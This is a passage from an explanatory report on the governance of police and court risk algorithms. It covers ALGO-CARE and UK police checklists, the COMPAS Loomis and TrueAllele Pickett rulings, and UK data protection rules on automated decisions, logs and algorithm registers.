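The CDEI accepted that sometimes they will. Its guidance says that an outcome "known to be accurate and effective" may be preferable to a more explainable one that is less accurate. That may be a reasonable trade for the van, because police can check the result against other evidence, such as the owner's phone records or another camera. The trade is less convincing for a forecast of what someone will do in two years' time, because nobody can check it when the officer has to decide.

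### From interim safeguard to checklist

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the heads of UK forces, took up ALGO-CARE quickly. *ALGOCARE* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), an entry in the police's online library of standards, records that the NPCC's Business Change Council and data analytics lead endorsed the framework. A review in September 2021 found it still current.

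It is less clear how much the endorsement required of forces. Grace wrote in 2019 that the NPCC had recommended the framework as an "interim safeguard". Sheffield Hallam University, on a page about his research, describes it as the national standard across the UK, which all national algorithmic tools should use from now on. Grace's description fits better with what police said at the time. *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, a 2020 report by the defence and security think tank RUSI for which researchers spoke to 69 people, found widespread concern in law enforcement about the lack of official national guidance. Those people called the gap urgent, so they probably did not think ALGO-CARE filled it.

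The CDEI's guidance recommended that any force developing a machine-learning algorithm pay specific attention to ALGO-CARE, which it reprinted with changes. Under Explainable, the information now had to be "intelligible" as well as appropriate, which is an improvement for readers. But the CDEI removed the comparisons with a gravity matrix and a forensic pathologist, which had given the clearest indication of how much explanation was intended.

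In 2023 the police chiefs endorsed a Covenant for Using AI in Policing. According to UKAuthority, its principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, and everyone who develops or uses AI in policing should give them "due regard". Chief constables and elected police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding them, with help from their ethics committees. Oswald and Urwin had found high-level principles of this sort too vague to work with in 2017.

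The detailed questions have moved to the Responsible AI Checklist, which the NPCC published with PROBabLE Futures, a research project that Oswald leads. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces building AI tools to read its guidance alongside the checklist, the covenant, and the NPCC's AI playbook and strategy, but does not list ALGO-CARE. The College also has wider guidance on data-driven technology, which forces should follow in proportion to the likely impact and risk. That guidance covers only overt use, so it does not help a suspect whom police identified with a covert tool.

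In *RUDI*, Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) call ALGO-CARE one of the most comprehensive frameworks, but found that forces still lacked national guidance on the practical work of building a model. Their own framework, RUDI (Rationale, Unification, Development and Implementation), covers the work from defining the problem and merging data to maintaining the finished tool. They based it partly on interviews at a large English force that had built a pilot tool for ranking suspects. They then tried out the opening stages with a smaller force, meeting eight times in 2024 to write a business case. The later stages have not been tested in this way.

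RUDI would make tracing easier in one respect, because it includes standard forms, called data cards and model cards, on which developers record where the data came from, how they tested the model and what its limits are. An investigator could use these years later, after the developers had left. Sayer and colleagues accept that it will not always be possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases they recommend justifying the choice of data and making the system traceable and auditable. That is a more realistic standard for a deep network than listing the impact of each factor, but it would document the process without giving the man with the van a reason for the output.

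### Whether forces use it

Completed ALGO-CARE forms are hard to find publicly, if any have been published. In January 2026, Devon and Cornwall Police (2026) answered a freedom of information request about their use of AI. They said that proposals go to a working group and then to the force's ethics committee, and that the Responsible AI Checklist "will be completed with the supplier". They did not provide a completed checklist or mention ALGO-CARE. Their AI systems were still in trials, and the only one they named, a tool for finding personal data in documents, had finished its trial.

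Other forces have disclosed less. In 2026, Humberside Police refused a request for a list of its data-driven systems and the data protection assessments for each, because collecting the information would take far more than the 18 hours the law allows. It also could not suggest a narrower request. A suspect there could not find out whether the force had done the assessments, though the refusal does not show that it skipped any. The RSA, a charity, asked every UK force whether it used AI or automated systems to make policing decisions, and reported in *Artificial intelligence in the police force* that only a small minority would confirm either way.

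The number of tools makes this more serious. In *Police use of AI*, written for the human rights organisation Liberty, Cardoso (2026) cites a PROBabLE Futures map of more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales, and argues that forces have introduced such systems for years without any governance or oversight. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, instead describes the covenant, the checklist and the ethics committees as "strong governance frameworks". Cardoso overstates her case, because the documents and committees exist, but techUK's list shows only that forces have been told what to do.

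It is unclear whether any suspect has relied on ALGO-CARE in court. The best-documented changes to police tools followed pressure from campaigners and the ICO. Grace (2023), in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom*, describes how an Amnesty International report led the Mayor of London's policing office to review the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police database that scored people for their risk of gang violence. The ICO also took enforcement action over the database's inaccuracy and lack of transparency, and the force scrapped it in February 2024. In Durham, the campaign group Big Brother Watch made the Mosaic codes in HART notorious, and the force later removed them, though accounts differ as to why. Grace notes that Kent Police's tool for deciding which crimes to investigate attracted far less attention, even though it could affect whether victims'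 cases were investigated at all.

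## COMPAS and secret formulas in American courts

ALGO-CARE relies on police forces to negotiate contracts that let outsiders inspect a tool. American courts have had to decide what a defendant can demand when the supplier keeps its formula secret. The best-known ruling is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, which concerned a risk score that a judge saw before sentencing a man to prison.

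Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the condition that the judge could still consider them. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which came with a printout from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that a company called Northpointe had designed to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment.

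COMPAS draws on a person's criminal file and an interview. Its report rated Loomis's risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending on three bars, each with a scale of one to ten, and he scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which together suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

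### The court's reasoning, step by step

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, relying on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his gender into account. All seven justices ruled against him.

On secrecy, the court first agreed that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information and to check the background report. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the lawyers never saw. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the principle to lesser penalties, because the defendant is in the best position to correct such a report.

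The justices then distinguished Loomis from the defendant in Gardner because Loomis had the same printout as the judge. But neither of them knew how COMPAS had reached the scores. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the software was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis was in much the same position as the prisoners in Doody, who knew the materials but not how the decision-maker had interpreted them.

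The court also said Loomis could verify the inputs. The printout listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Being able to check these answers is a safeguard, but they were only part of what went into the score. According to Northpointe's guide, COMPAS relied largely on criminal history but also made limited use of other factors, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. These are harder to verify than a number of arrests.

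The weakest step was the claim that Loomis could challenge the scores themselves by pointing to other facts. Suppose a man scores 8 and finds that his record shows 12 arrests when it should show nine. Here are two invented formulas that would both have given him an 8:

- Formula A starts at 2 and adds half a point per arrest. With nine arrests his score falls to 6.5.
- Formula B gives 5 points for having more than five arrests and 3 for being under 30. With nine arrests his score is still 8.

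The defendant can prove the error, but neither he nor the judge can tell whether it affected the score. He could instead tell the judge that he has found a job. If the formula already includes employment, a judge who lowers the risk estimate because of the job counts it twice.

Anyone without a scoring tool's formula can check the tool only by comparing many people's scores with what they went on to do, as Urwin did with HART. New York had done this for COMPAS and found it satisfactory. Researchers in California could not recommend it in 2007. A second study there in 2010 found it reliable, but its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of its own population, so Loomis had neither the formula nor a local test of how often COMPAS was right.

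The secrecy also affected the argument about gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the State said the tool scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court upheld the use of gender without deciding which account was right, reasoning that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women. It also said Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender, which would have been hard to prove when nobody in the courtroom could say how gender had affected the score.

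Finally, the court found that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge said after the sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned it. The outcome may well have been the same, but the judge also said the score had reinforced his view, and it is hard for anyone to know afterwards how sure they would have been without that reinforcement.

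### The cautions

The court did not let judges use COMPAS freely. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report containing a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning that:

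- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

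The limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when asking whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison him. When the alternative to probation is prison, as it was for Loomis, these are nearly the same question. The warnings also contain no guidance on how far to discount a score of 8.

Two justices wrote separately about these difficulties. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining its product, but the court refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote.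 The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

### What outsiders found without the formula

Two months before the ruling, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had the defendants' scores and later records but not the formula. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, ProPublica found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS, and that white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants.

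Both sides could be right, as an invented example of two groups of 100 people shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast high | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Forecast low | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| High forecasts that are right | 60% | 60% |
| People who don't reoffend but get a high forecast | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| People who reoffend but get a low forecast | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

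A high forecast is equally reliable for both groups, which is the kind of fairness Northpointe defended. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get one as such a person in group B, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica criticized. The gap arises because half of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B. Statisticians have since proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make its forecasts equally reliable for both and also give both the same error rates. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, even if the formula is published. The reoffending rates may also be misleading, because studies usually count arrests or charges, and police may arrest one group more readily than another.

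Researchers have reported that much simpler models can predict as accurately as COMPAS. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a model with only two, age and number of earlier convictions, matched its accuracy. If so, courts could have had equally good forecasts from a rule that a defendant could work out on paper, instead of a secret formula. But two tools can be equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person, so these results do not reveal how COMPAS works or why Loomis scored high.

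### The DNA software case

Corey Pickett had more success in court than Loomis. Police arrested him after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Some of the DNA samples from the guns and a ski mask were too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its software, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask. Such software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by the probability if a stranger did.

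Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, about the software's reliability. Perlin said the code had about 170,000 lines and would take one person about eight and a half years to read. The company would allow only a supervised inspection with handwritten notes, and wanted an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach of confidentiality. The trial judge refused the defence request.

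In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and makes leaks punishable. The judges reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information, and a protective order can do that without keeping the information from the defence. A defendant must still show a particular need. The trial judge considers whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, how specific the request is, how to protect the company and anything else unusual about the case.

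Cybergenetics pointed to 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Eighteen courts had already refused defendants independent access to the code, but the appeal judges thought many had simply followed an early ruling that rested on Perlin's own evidence. They also noted that a likelihood ratio, the measure of how strongly a mixed stain points to one man, has no true value to test it against. A laboratory can check a breathalyser, by contrast, against a blood sample.

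The defence's best argument came from problems found in rival programs. Reviewers of the code for New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool found that it dropped some DNA data from its calculation without notifying the user, which could exaggerate the evidence against a suspect. The city had used the tool in thousands of prosecutions. STRmix, another rival, was a weaker example because, as the judges acknowledged, testing rather than code review had first revealed its errors. STRmix (2021) later complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

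Brookings' *It's time to end the trade secret evidentiary privilege* calls the New Jersey court the first in the country to reject such a privilege, but the ruling was narrower than that suggests. The court accepted that the code was a trade secret, and it dealt only with new DNA software at a hearing on whether expert evidence was reliable enough for trial. Loomis had no such hearing, because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. He also argued that judges should never consider COMPAS, whereas Pickett asked to examine the software.

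### What source code leaves out

Source code was useful in the DNA cases because programmers had written the scientific assumptions into it. But the code of a machine-learning program may contain little more than instructions to open an image, multiply the pixels by learned weights stored in a separate file and report the highest score. Two networks with identical code but different weights could give different answers about the same image.

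Reading the code can still show which inputs the program uses, how it treats missing information and whether it silently discards data. The separate training code can show choices that aren't visible in the finished model. In HART's case, it should show how much extra weight Durham gave to missing a serious offender. But it would not contain the forest's decision points, which the computer worked out from past cases.

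A defence expert therefore also needs the version of the trained model that the police used, its settings and the means to run it. The expert can then correct a wrong input and rerun the model, which Loomis could not do. Information about the training data would help show whether the model suits people like the defendant. If COMPAS simply adds up weighted answers, its weights would explain most of a score, unlike the weights of a deep network.

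### When the supplier refuses

A court order achieves little if the company will not cooperate. In *State v. Carr* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024), prosecutors wanted to use a report from Cybercheck, a product sold only to law enforcement, to place two brothers near a murder. The defence asked for Cybercheck's algorithms. The product's creator, Adam Mosher, had offered defence experts in another case an in-person demonstration, but he would not send the information out "even under a protective order". The trial judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to produce the information and excluded the evidence when they did not.

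The appeal court reversed this because the judge should have tried something less severe, such as postponing the trial so that the defence could subpoena the company. The defence lawyers had also waited until two weeks before trial to ask for an order. The court did not decide whether a private company that works only for the police should count as part of the State, which would make its files easier to demand. Following ALGO-CARE's advice to secure disclosure rights in the first contract would have avoided much of this dispute.

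Legislation could remove the obstacle more directly. The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, introduced in Congress in February 2024, would have abolished the trade secret privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal cases, but it did not become law. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler had recommended an earlier version of the bill in Senate testimony the month before (Wexler, 2024).

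The main federal proposal of 2025 and 2026, Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, addresses reliability rather than secrecy. It would apply the existing test for expert evidence to some machine-generated evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public comment period ran until February 2026, and in June the committee responsible for federal court rules sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. A reliability rule might push suppliers towards openness, since prosecutors could find it hard to prove that software works if nobody outside the company can examine it. But it would govern evidence in federal courts, so it would not help a defendant in Loomis's position.

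## UK data protection law and public registers of police algorithms

The UK's rules on automated decisions are in data protection law, and they apply to police work long before a case reaches court. Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* governs police forces and other public bodies when they use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Most other organisations follow the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in both regimes. The new police rules, sections 50A to 50D of the 2018 Act, took effect on 5 February 2026.

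### How the rule changed

Under the old rule, a force could not take a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. Now it can, if it has safeguards in place. The table compares the two rules, using section 50 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* as Parliament first passed it.

| | Before 5 February 2026 | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No automated significant decision unless the law required or authorised it | Forces may automate, with safeguards; a ban with exceptions remains where the decision uses sensitive data |
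| Telling the person | Written notice as soon as reasonably practicable | Information about the decision, with no set form or deadline |
| The person's challenge | One month to ask the force to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated | A chance to make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the decision, with no cut-off date |
| The force's reply | Within a month, in writing, with the steps taken and the outcome | No set deadline |
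| Policing exemption | None in the section | The force may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons if a human reconsiders the decision |

People no longer have only one month to ask for human review of an automated decision, which helps those who may not see the letter in time. But forces no longer have a deadline for responding, which does not help the person asking. Section 54 gives forces a month to answer requests for a copy of personal data or for its correction, but does not apply that limit to requests for human review. Ministers could set a deadline for those responses by regulations.

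The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) argued that the old rules were so complex that forces could not tell when they were allowed to automate decisions, which limited their use of automation against crime. Another explanation is that forces had little interest in automating such decisions. The ICO's guide for police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, described automated decisions with adverse outcomes as "rarely used" in law enforcement. If so, few people were ever entitled to written notice under the old rules, and the effect of the new rules depends on how much police now choose to automate.

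The change probably does not help anyone HART assessed. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK GDPR version does not apply to decisions taken before February 2026, and the police version took effect on the same day.

The old ban still applies to sensitive data, which includes data revealing racial or ethnic origin or political opinions, health data, and biometric data that police use to identify someone. Under section 50B, a force may automate a significant decision based even partly on such data only if the law requires or authorises the decision, or if the person has explicitly agreed to the force using all the data it is based on, which suspects will seldom have done.

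### Which decisions count

The safeguards apply only if a decision is significant and also has no meaningful human involvement.

Section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018* defines a significant decision as one that has an adverse legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant adverse effect". The UK GDPR definition omits the word "adverse", so it also covers decisions in a person's favour. The difference matters little to most suspects, who are unlikely to challenge an automated decision to drop their case.

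Neither law lists examples, but *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives some. Refusing someone a benefit or issuing a penalty has a legal effect. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can have a similarly significant effect. The ICO also thinks a system takes a "decision" only if it evaluates somebody's data, so a shop's payment system that rejects a type of card doesn't count, because it only applies a rule that a human made earlier.

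A decision is automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't explain "meaningful", except that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their behaviour. Forecasts like HART's are profiling. In its draft, the ICO expects the human to:

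- review the decision at a point when they can still change the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office expects a human to be involved in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. Organisations should also record how the human took part.

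These tests are stricter than the one for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would fall outside that definition if an officer could reject the result, even if the officer never does so. Police can come under the intelligence services' rules during joint operations if the Home Secretary approves and national security requires it.

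Ministers can also change the police test for meaningful human involvement. Under section 50D, they may make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, declaring that certain cases do or do not meet it. For example, they could decide whether quick approvals by an officer with a queue of alerts are enough.

Police have had little guidance on these rules written for them. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) introduces draft guidance that covers only the UK GDPR, and refers police to the ICO's guide to law enforcement. In July 2026 that guide still described the repealed rule, under a notice that it was being reviewed. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), a summary for law enforcement agencies updated in June 2026, referred them to the draft. The draft is still the best indication of the ICO's views, because the police and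 UK GDPR tests for human involvement use the same words. In an impact assessment of the draft, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, and the ICO must then produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The four safeguards and the exemption

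When a decision meets both tests, section 50C requires the force to have measures that:

1. give the person information about the decision;
2. let them make representations, meaning put their side of the case;
3. let them obtain human intervention;
4. let them contest the decision.

The section does not use the word "explanation", although the ICO's older guide for police listed one among a person's rights. How much people are told therefore depends largely on how broadly courts and the regulator interpret "information". According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the same words in the UK GDPR require an organisation to explain concisely how and why it reached the particular decision, not just repeat a general privacy notice. Someone refused a loan, for example, might need to know what data the system used, the period it covered and which risk factors it identified.

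The ICO also recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the "key decision points". This would suit a short decision tree. HART could also have produced a trail, but it would have contained thousands of decision points per suspect, none of them obviously key. A force using such a tool would have to choose between a complete trail and one that a suspect could use.

Human intervention happens after an automated decision, at the person's request, unlike human involvement, which happens before the decision and stops it being automated. The ICO expects the reviewer to see all the data the system used and any new information from the person, and to have the power to change the result. It also suggests that organisations count how often reviewers change results, since frequent changes may point to a faulty system.

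Police can avoid all four safeguards. The exemption, which has no counterpart in the UK GDPR rules, applies where a force needs it for one of these reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an inquiry, investigation or procedure;
- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of a sentence;
- to protect public security, national security or other people's rights and freedoms.

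In return, the force must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The government calls this "Active Human Review" and justifies it by citing the risk of tipping off a suspect.

Suppose software flags a man as a likely drug courier and automatically adds his car to a list, so that patrols stop him whenever a camera reads his number plate. Inviting him to contest this would ruin the investigation, but without the exemption the force would have to tell him or involve an officer in every flag. Under the exemption, the force doesn't have to tell him, and an officer reviews the flag the next morning and removes him from the list if it was a mistake. The review gives him some protection, though patrols may already have stopped him by then.

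However, the man may never find out about the flag. When a force restricts someone's access to their data under section 45, it may do so only for as long as necessary, must record its reasons, and must show the ICO that record on request. The person can also ask the ICO to check whether the restriction was lawful. Section 50C contains none of these safeguards. It is unclear whether the force must tell the man about the flag once the investigation is over. The section itself also doesn't require any record that would help an auditor find out whether the force applied the exemption too readily.

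### Three invented cases

In a hypothetical case, a woman reports that a stranger punched her outside a bar. Software estimates an 8% chance of solving the case, closes the report without any human reading it, and sends her a text message. Kent Police uses a similar system, the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, for minor assaults and public order offences. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) explains that staff answer eight questions about the offence, and a statistical model helps to produce a recommendation to investigate, close the case pending further evidence, or refer it to a supervisor. Unlike the hypothetical system, Kent's process includes a two-step review of the case.

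No human was involved in the decision, so the dispute is over whether it is significant. The force might say nobody has a legal right to have a particular crime investigated. She could reply that the ICO's draft lists access to essential public services among the interests that matter, and that an effect can be greater for someone at risk, for example if the attacker knows where she lives. The draft advises organisations that can't reliably separate the people seriously affected from the rest to apply the safeguards to everyone. If she wins, she should learn that software closed her report and what counted against it, perhaps the lack of a named suspect or of any footage. She can then send the bar's CCTV and ask an officer to look. If she loses, she has only the text message. The force could hardly use the exemption against her, since the reason would seldom help her attacker.

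The safeguards also depend on how the software is designed. If a superintendent had ordered it to close every assault report without a named suspect, the force could argue, following the ICO's payment card example, that a human took the decision in advance. The person who reported the assault would then have no safeguards, even though her report would still be closed without anyone reading it.

A custody officer refused a man of 24 a place on a rehabilitation scheme, so on paper a human made the decision. If the force's records showed that officers accepted the software's risk score in all 400 of last year's cases, that wouldn't prove they were rubber-stamping, because they might have considered each case and agreed. It would be stronger evidence if they usually clicked "accept" within five seconds, or couldn't say what information the tool used. Since the risk score is a form of profiling,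 the Act also requires anyone judging whether the officer's involvement was meaningful to consider how much of the decision came from the score.

Before relying on officers' judgment, a force could test how much the software influences it by having them make their own forecasts without seeing the software's, as Durham's officers did. If they agreed with the tool 56% of the time without seeing its score and 100% of the time after seeing it, they would be following the score over their own judgment in nearly half the cases.

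If the decision was automated, a refusal would probably count as significant because it moves the suspect towards prosecution. He should then be told what the software forecast and which factors contributed, and could ask for a fresh human review. But the force itself first judges whether its officers are meaningfully involved, and if it decides they are, it owes him none of this. It ought to have evidence for that judgement, because section 56 requires forces to be able to show that they comply with Part 3. To challenge the judgement, he would first need to know that there was a forecast, and the safeguard that would have told him applies only if the officer's role was a formality.

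For example, software might compare a still from a shop's CCTV with custody photographs and return a name. An officer compares the two pictures herself, checks that the man wasn't in prison that day, finds that he lives nearby and decides to arrest him. Because she has the authority to disregard the match and has considered other evidence, this is very likely meaningful human involvement, which means the decision isn't automated. The man then has no rights under section 50C, even if the match was wrong. Other law may oblige police to disclose the match if the case reaches court.

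If the officer had only confirmed whatever name appeared, the decision would have counted as automated. Because the match uses biometric data to identify the man, section 50B would then forbid the decision unless the law authorised it or he had explicitly consented. A force that uses face matching therefore has a strong reason to make its officers' checks real and to keep proof of them, though that proof helps a wrongly arrested man only if somebody shows it to him.

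### Logs without reasons

Section 62 of the Act requires forces to keep automatic logs of who did what and when as people or systems collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in an automated system. Until August 2025, when someone consulted or disclosed data, the log also had to make it possible to establish the justification. Section 82 of the 2025 Act removed that requirement by deleting the words "justification for, and" in two places.

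The *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) gave two arguments for dropping the duty to record a reason for looking up personal data. The first was that officers had to enter each reason by hand, and ending this would save up to 1.5 million hours a year, worth about £42.8 million. That is about £28.50 an hour, so the figure appears to be the value of officers' time, not cash that forces would get back. The second was that the reasons did not help catch wrongdoers, because an officer misusing the system was unlikely to enter the real reason, and investigators rarely relied on them.

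The second argument is strong for the purpose the government had in mind. A false reason can still help an investigator, who can check "burglary inquiry" against the list of burglaries, and a false entry is harder to excuse than a blank one. But if investigators seldom made such checks, little is lost in practice by dropping the typed reason. The ICO's *What can we use logs for?* (2025) gives the example of an employee who searches historic files to check on a friend. The log shows who opened the system, when, what they could see and what they did, so the organisation can discipline the employee without a typed reason.

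The change does more harm to tracing, because tracing also concerns honest officers. Suppose the logs show that a detective opened a man's file six days before his arrest. She may have done so because a witness named him or because software flagged him. Under the old rules, the log should have included her reason, and she could have truthfully entered "system alert" without admitting any wrongdoing. The log no longer has to include it, so if software did prompt the investigation, the man's lawyer might not find out. Forces can still choose to record reasons, and the case file may contain the answer anyway.

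The times in the remaining entries could show whether the officer opened the man's record before accepting the custody forecast, or accepted it without looking at anything else. The ICO's *What is logging?* (2025) treats "analysing" information as consultation, so a log should probably also show that someone ran the tool. But the log need not show the score or the software version, so it isn't a decision record.

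Section 66, which is about security, comes closer to requiring one. After assessing the risks, a force must take measures to ensure that it can establish "the precise details of any processing that takes place". Read broadly, this would cover the inputs, version and output of a forecasting tool, but neither section gives the person affected a right to see the results. The ICO can demand the logs, and a force may use them only to check that processing is lawful, to monitor itself and discipline staff, to keep data secure, or for criminal proceedings. A defendant might therefore get the logs through his trial, but the woman whose report the software closed would probably have to persuade the ICO to look at them.

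The ICO (2025) consulted privately on its new logging guidance, together with guidance on consent and national security. It received 11 responses across all three subjects, including some from police and investigatory services.

### Asking for one's own data

People have a right, known as subject access, to ask a force for their data regardless of how much a human was involved in the decision. It is therefore the main route for suspects in the second and third cases. Under section 45, the force must confirm whether it holds data about the person, provide a copy, and explain why it uses the data, who has received it and, if known, where it came from. The force has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex or the person has made several. It only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, and if it reasonably needs the person to narrow the request, the time limit is paused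 until they do.

The man refused rehabilitation could use section 45 to get his forecast and the information behind it, since both are data about him, but not to find out how the software turned one into the other. The information may be more useful to him than that explanation, because section 46 lets him demand a correction if, for example, three of the intelligence reports are about someone else with his name. If nobody can establish whether a report is accurate, the force must restrict its use. It must also send corrections to anyone it shared the data with. But section 46 does not require the force to run the forecast again, so his refusal could still be based on the uncorrected file.

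Police can restrict a person's access to their personal data where this is necessary and proportionate to protect an investigation, prosecution, public security or other people's rights. Normally they must tell the person in writing that they have done so and why, but they can withhold this too if it would defeat the purpose of the restriction, for example by revealing an investigation. The person may then be unable to tell whether the police are justifiably withholding data or hold none.

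Someone who suspects that a police force has withheld information from them can ask the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to check. The ICO investigates as it thinks appropriate and reports whether it is satisfied that the restriction was lawful. This check is useful because the ICO can see material that the person cannot, but the person learns only whether the force was entitled to withhold it. They can also go to court.

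Section 44 might require police to notify some suspects who have not made a request. In "specific cases", a force must provide whatever further information a person needs to exercise their rights, and the Act's example is data that police collected without the person's knowledge. A lawyer could argue that a force should tell a man about a forecast because he can't correct its inputs if he has never heard of it. That reading would require notice about advisory tools, which sections 50A to 50D do not. Even if the argument succeeded, the same policing restrictions would apply.

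### Registers and published assessments

A suspect who knows which tools his police force uses can request his forecast from a named system. If he instead asks for everything the force holds on him, it may ask him to narrow the request. In 2022 he would have struggled to find the system's name, as Zilka and colleagues knew of no comprehensive list of the technologies used in UK criminal justice. They compiled a partial list from government websites, freedom of information replies, news articles and conversations with police officers, but could not always tell whether a force still used a tool. One tool they found, at Avon and Somerset Police, scored offenders from 0 to 100 by combining how likely they were to offend with how much harm they might do.

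The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools. A public body writes a short summary in plain language, then a longer account of who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses and what the risks are. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments but voluntary for police forces. Hampshire and Thames Valley police published a record for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse, but most forces' tools have no such record.

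The government also plans a register of police AI under PoliceAI, its national programme. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes the programme as a hub to speed up investigations by automating tasks such as sorting evidence, transcription and analysing case files, which could free 3,000 officers for other work. The same organisation would be promoting the tools and publishing the list of them. The register might be more complete as a result, since the hub would know what it had supplied, but the hub would have less reason to publish disappointing results. Zilka and colleagues wanted documentation to include a tool's goal, why the force preferred it to other options and how the force would monitor it. A register with only names and purposes would notify suspects of the tools but omit the force's reasons for choosing them and its plans for monitoring them.

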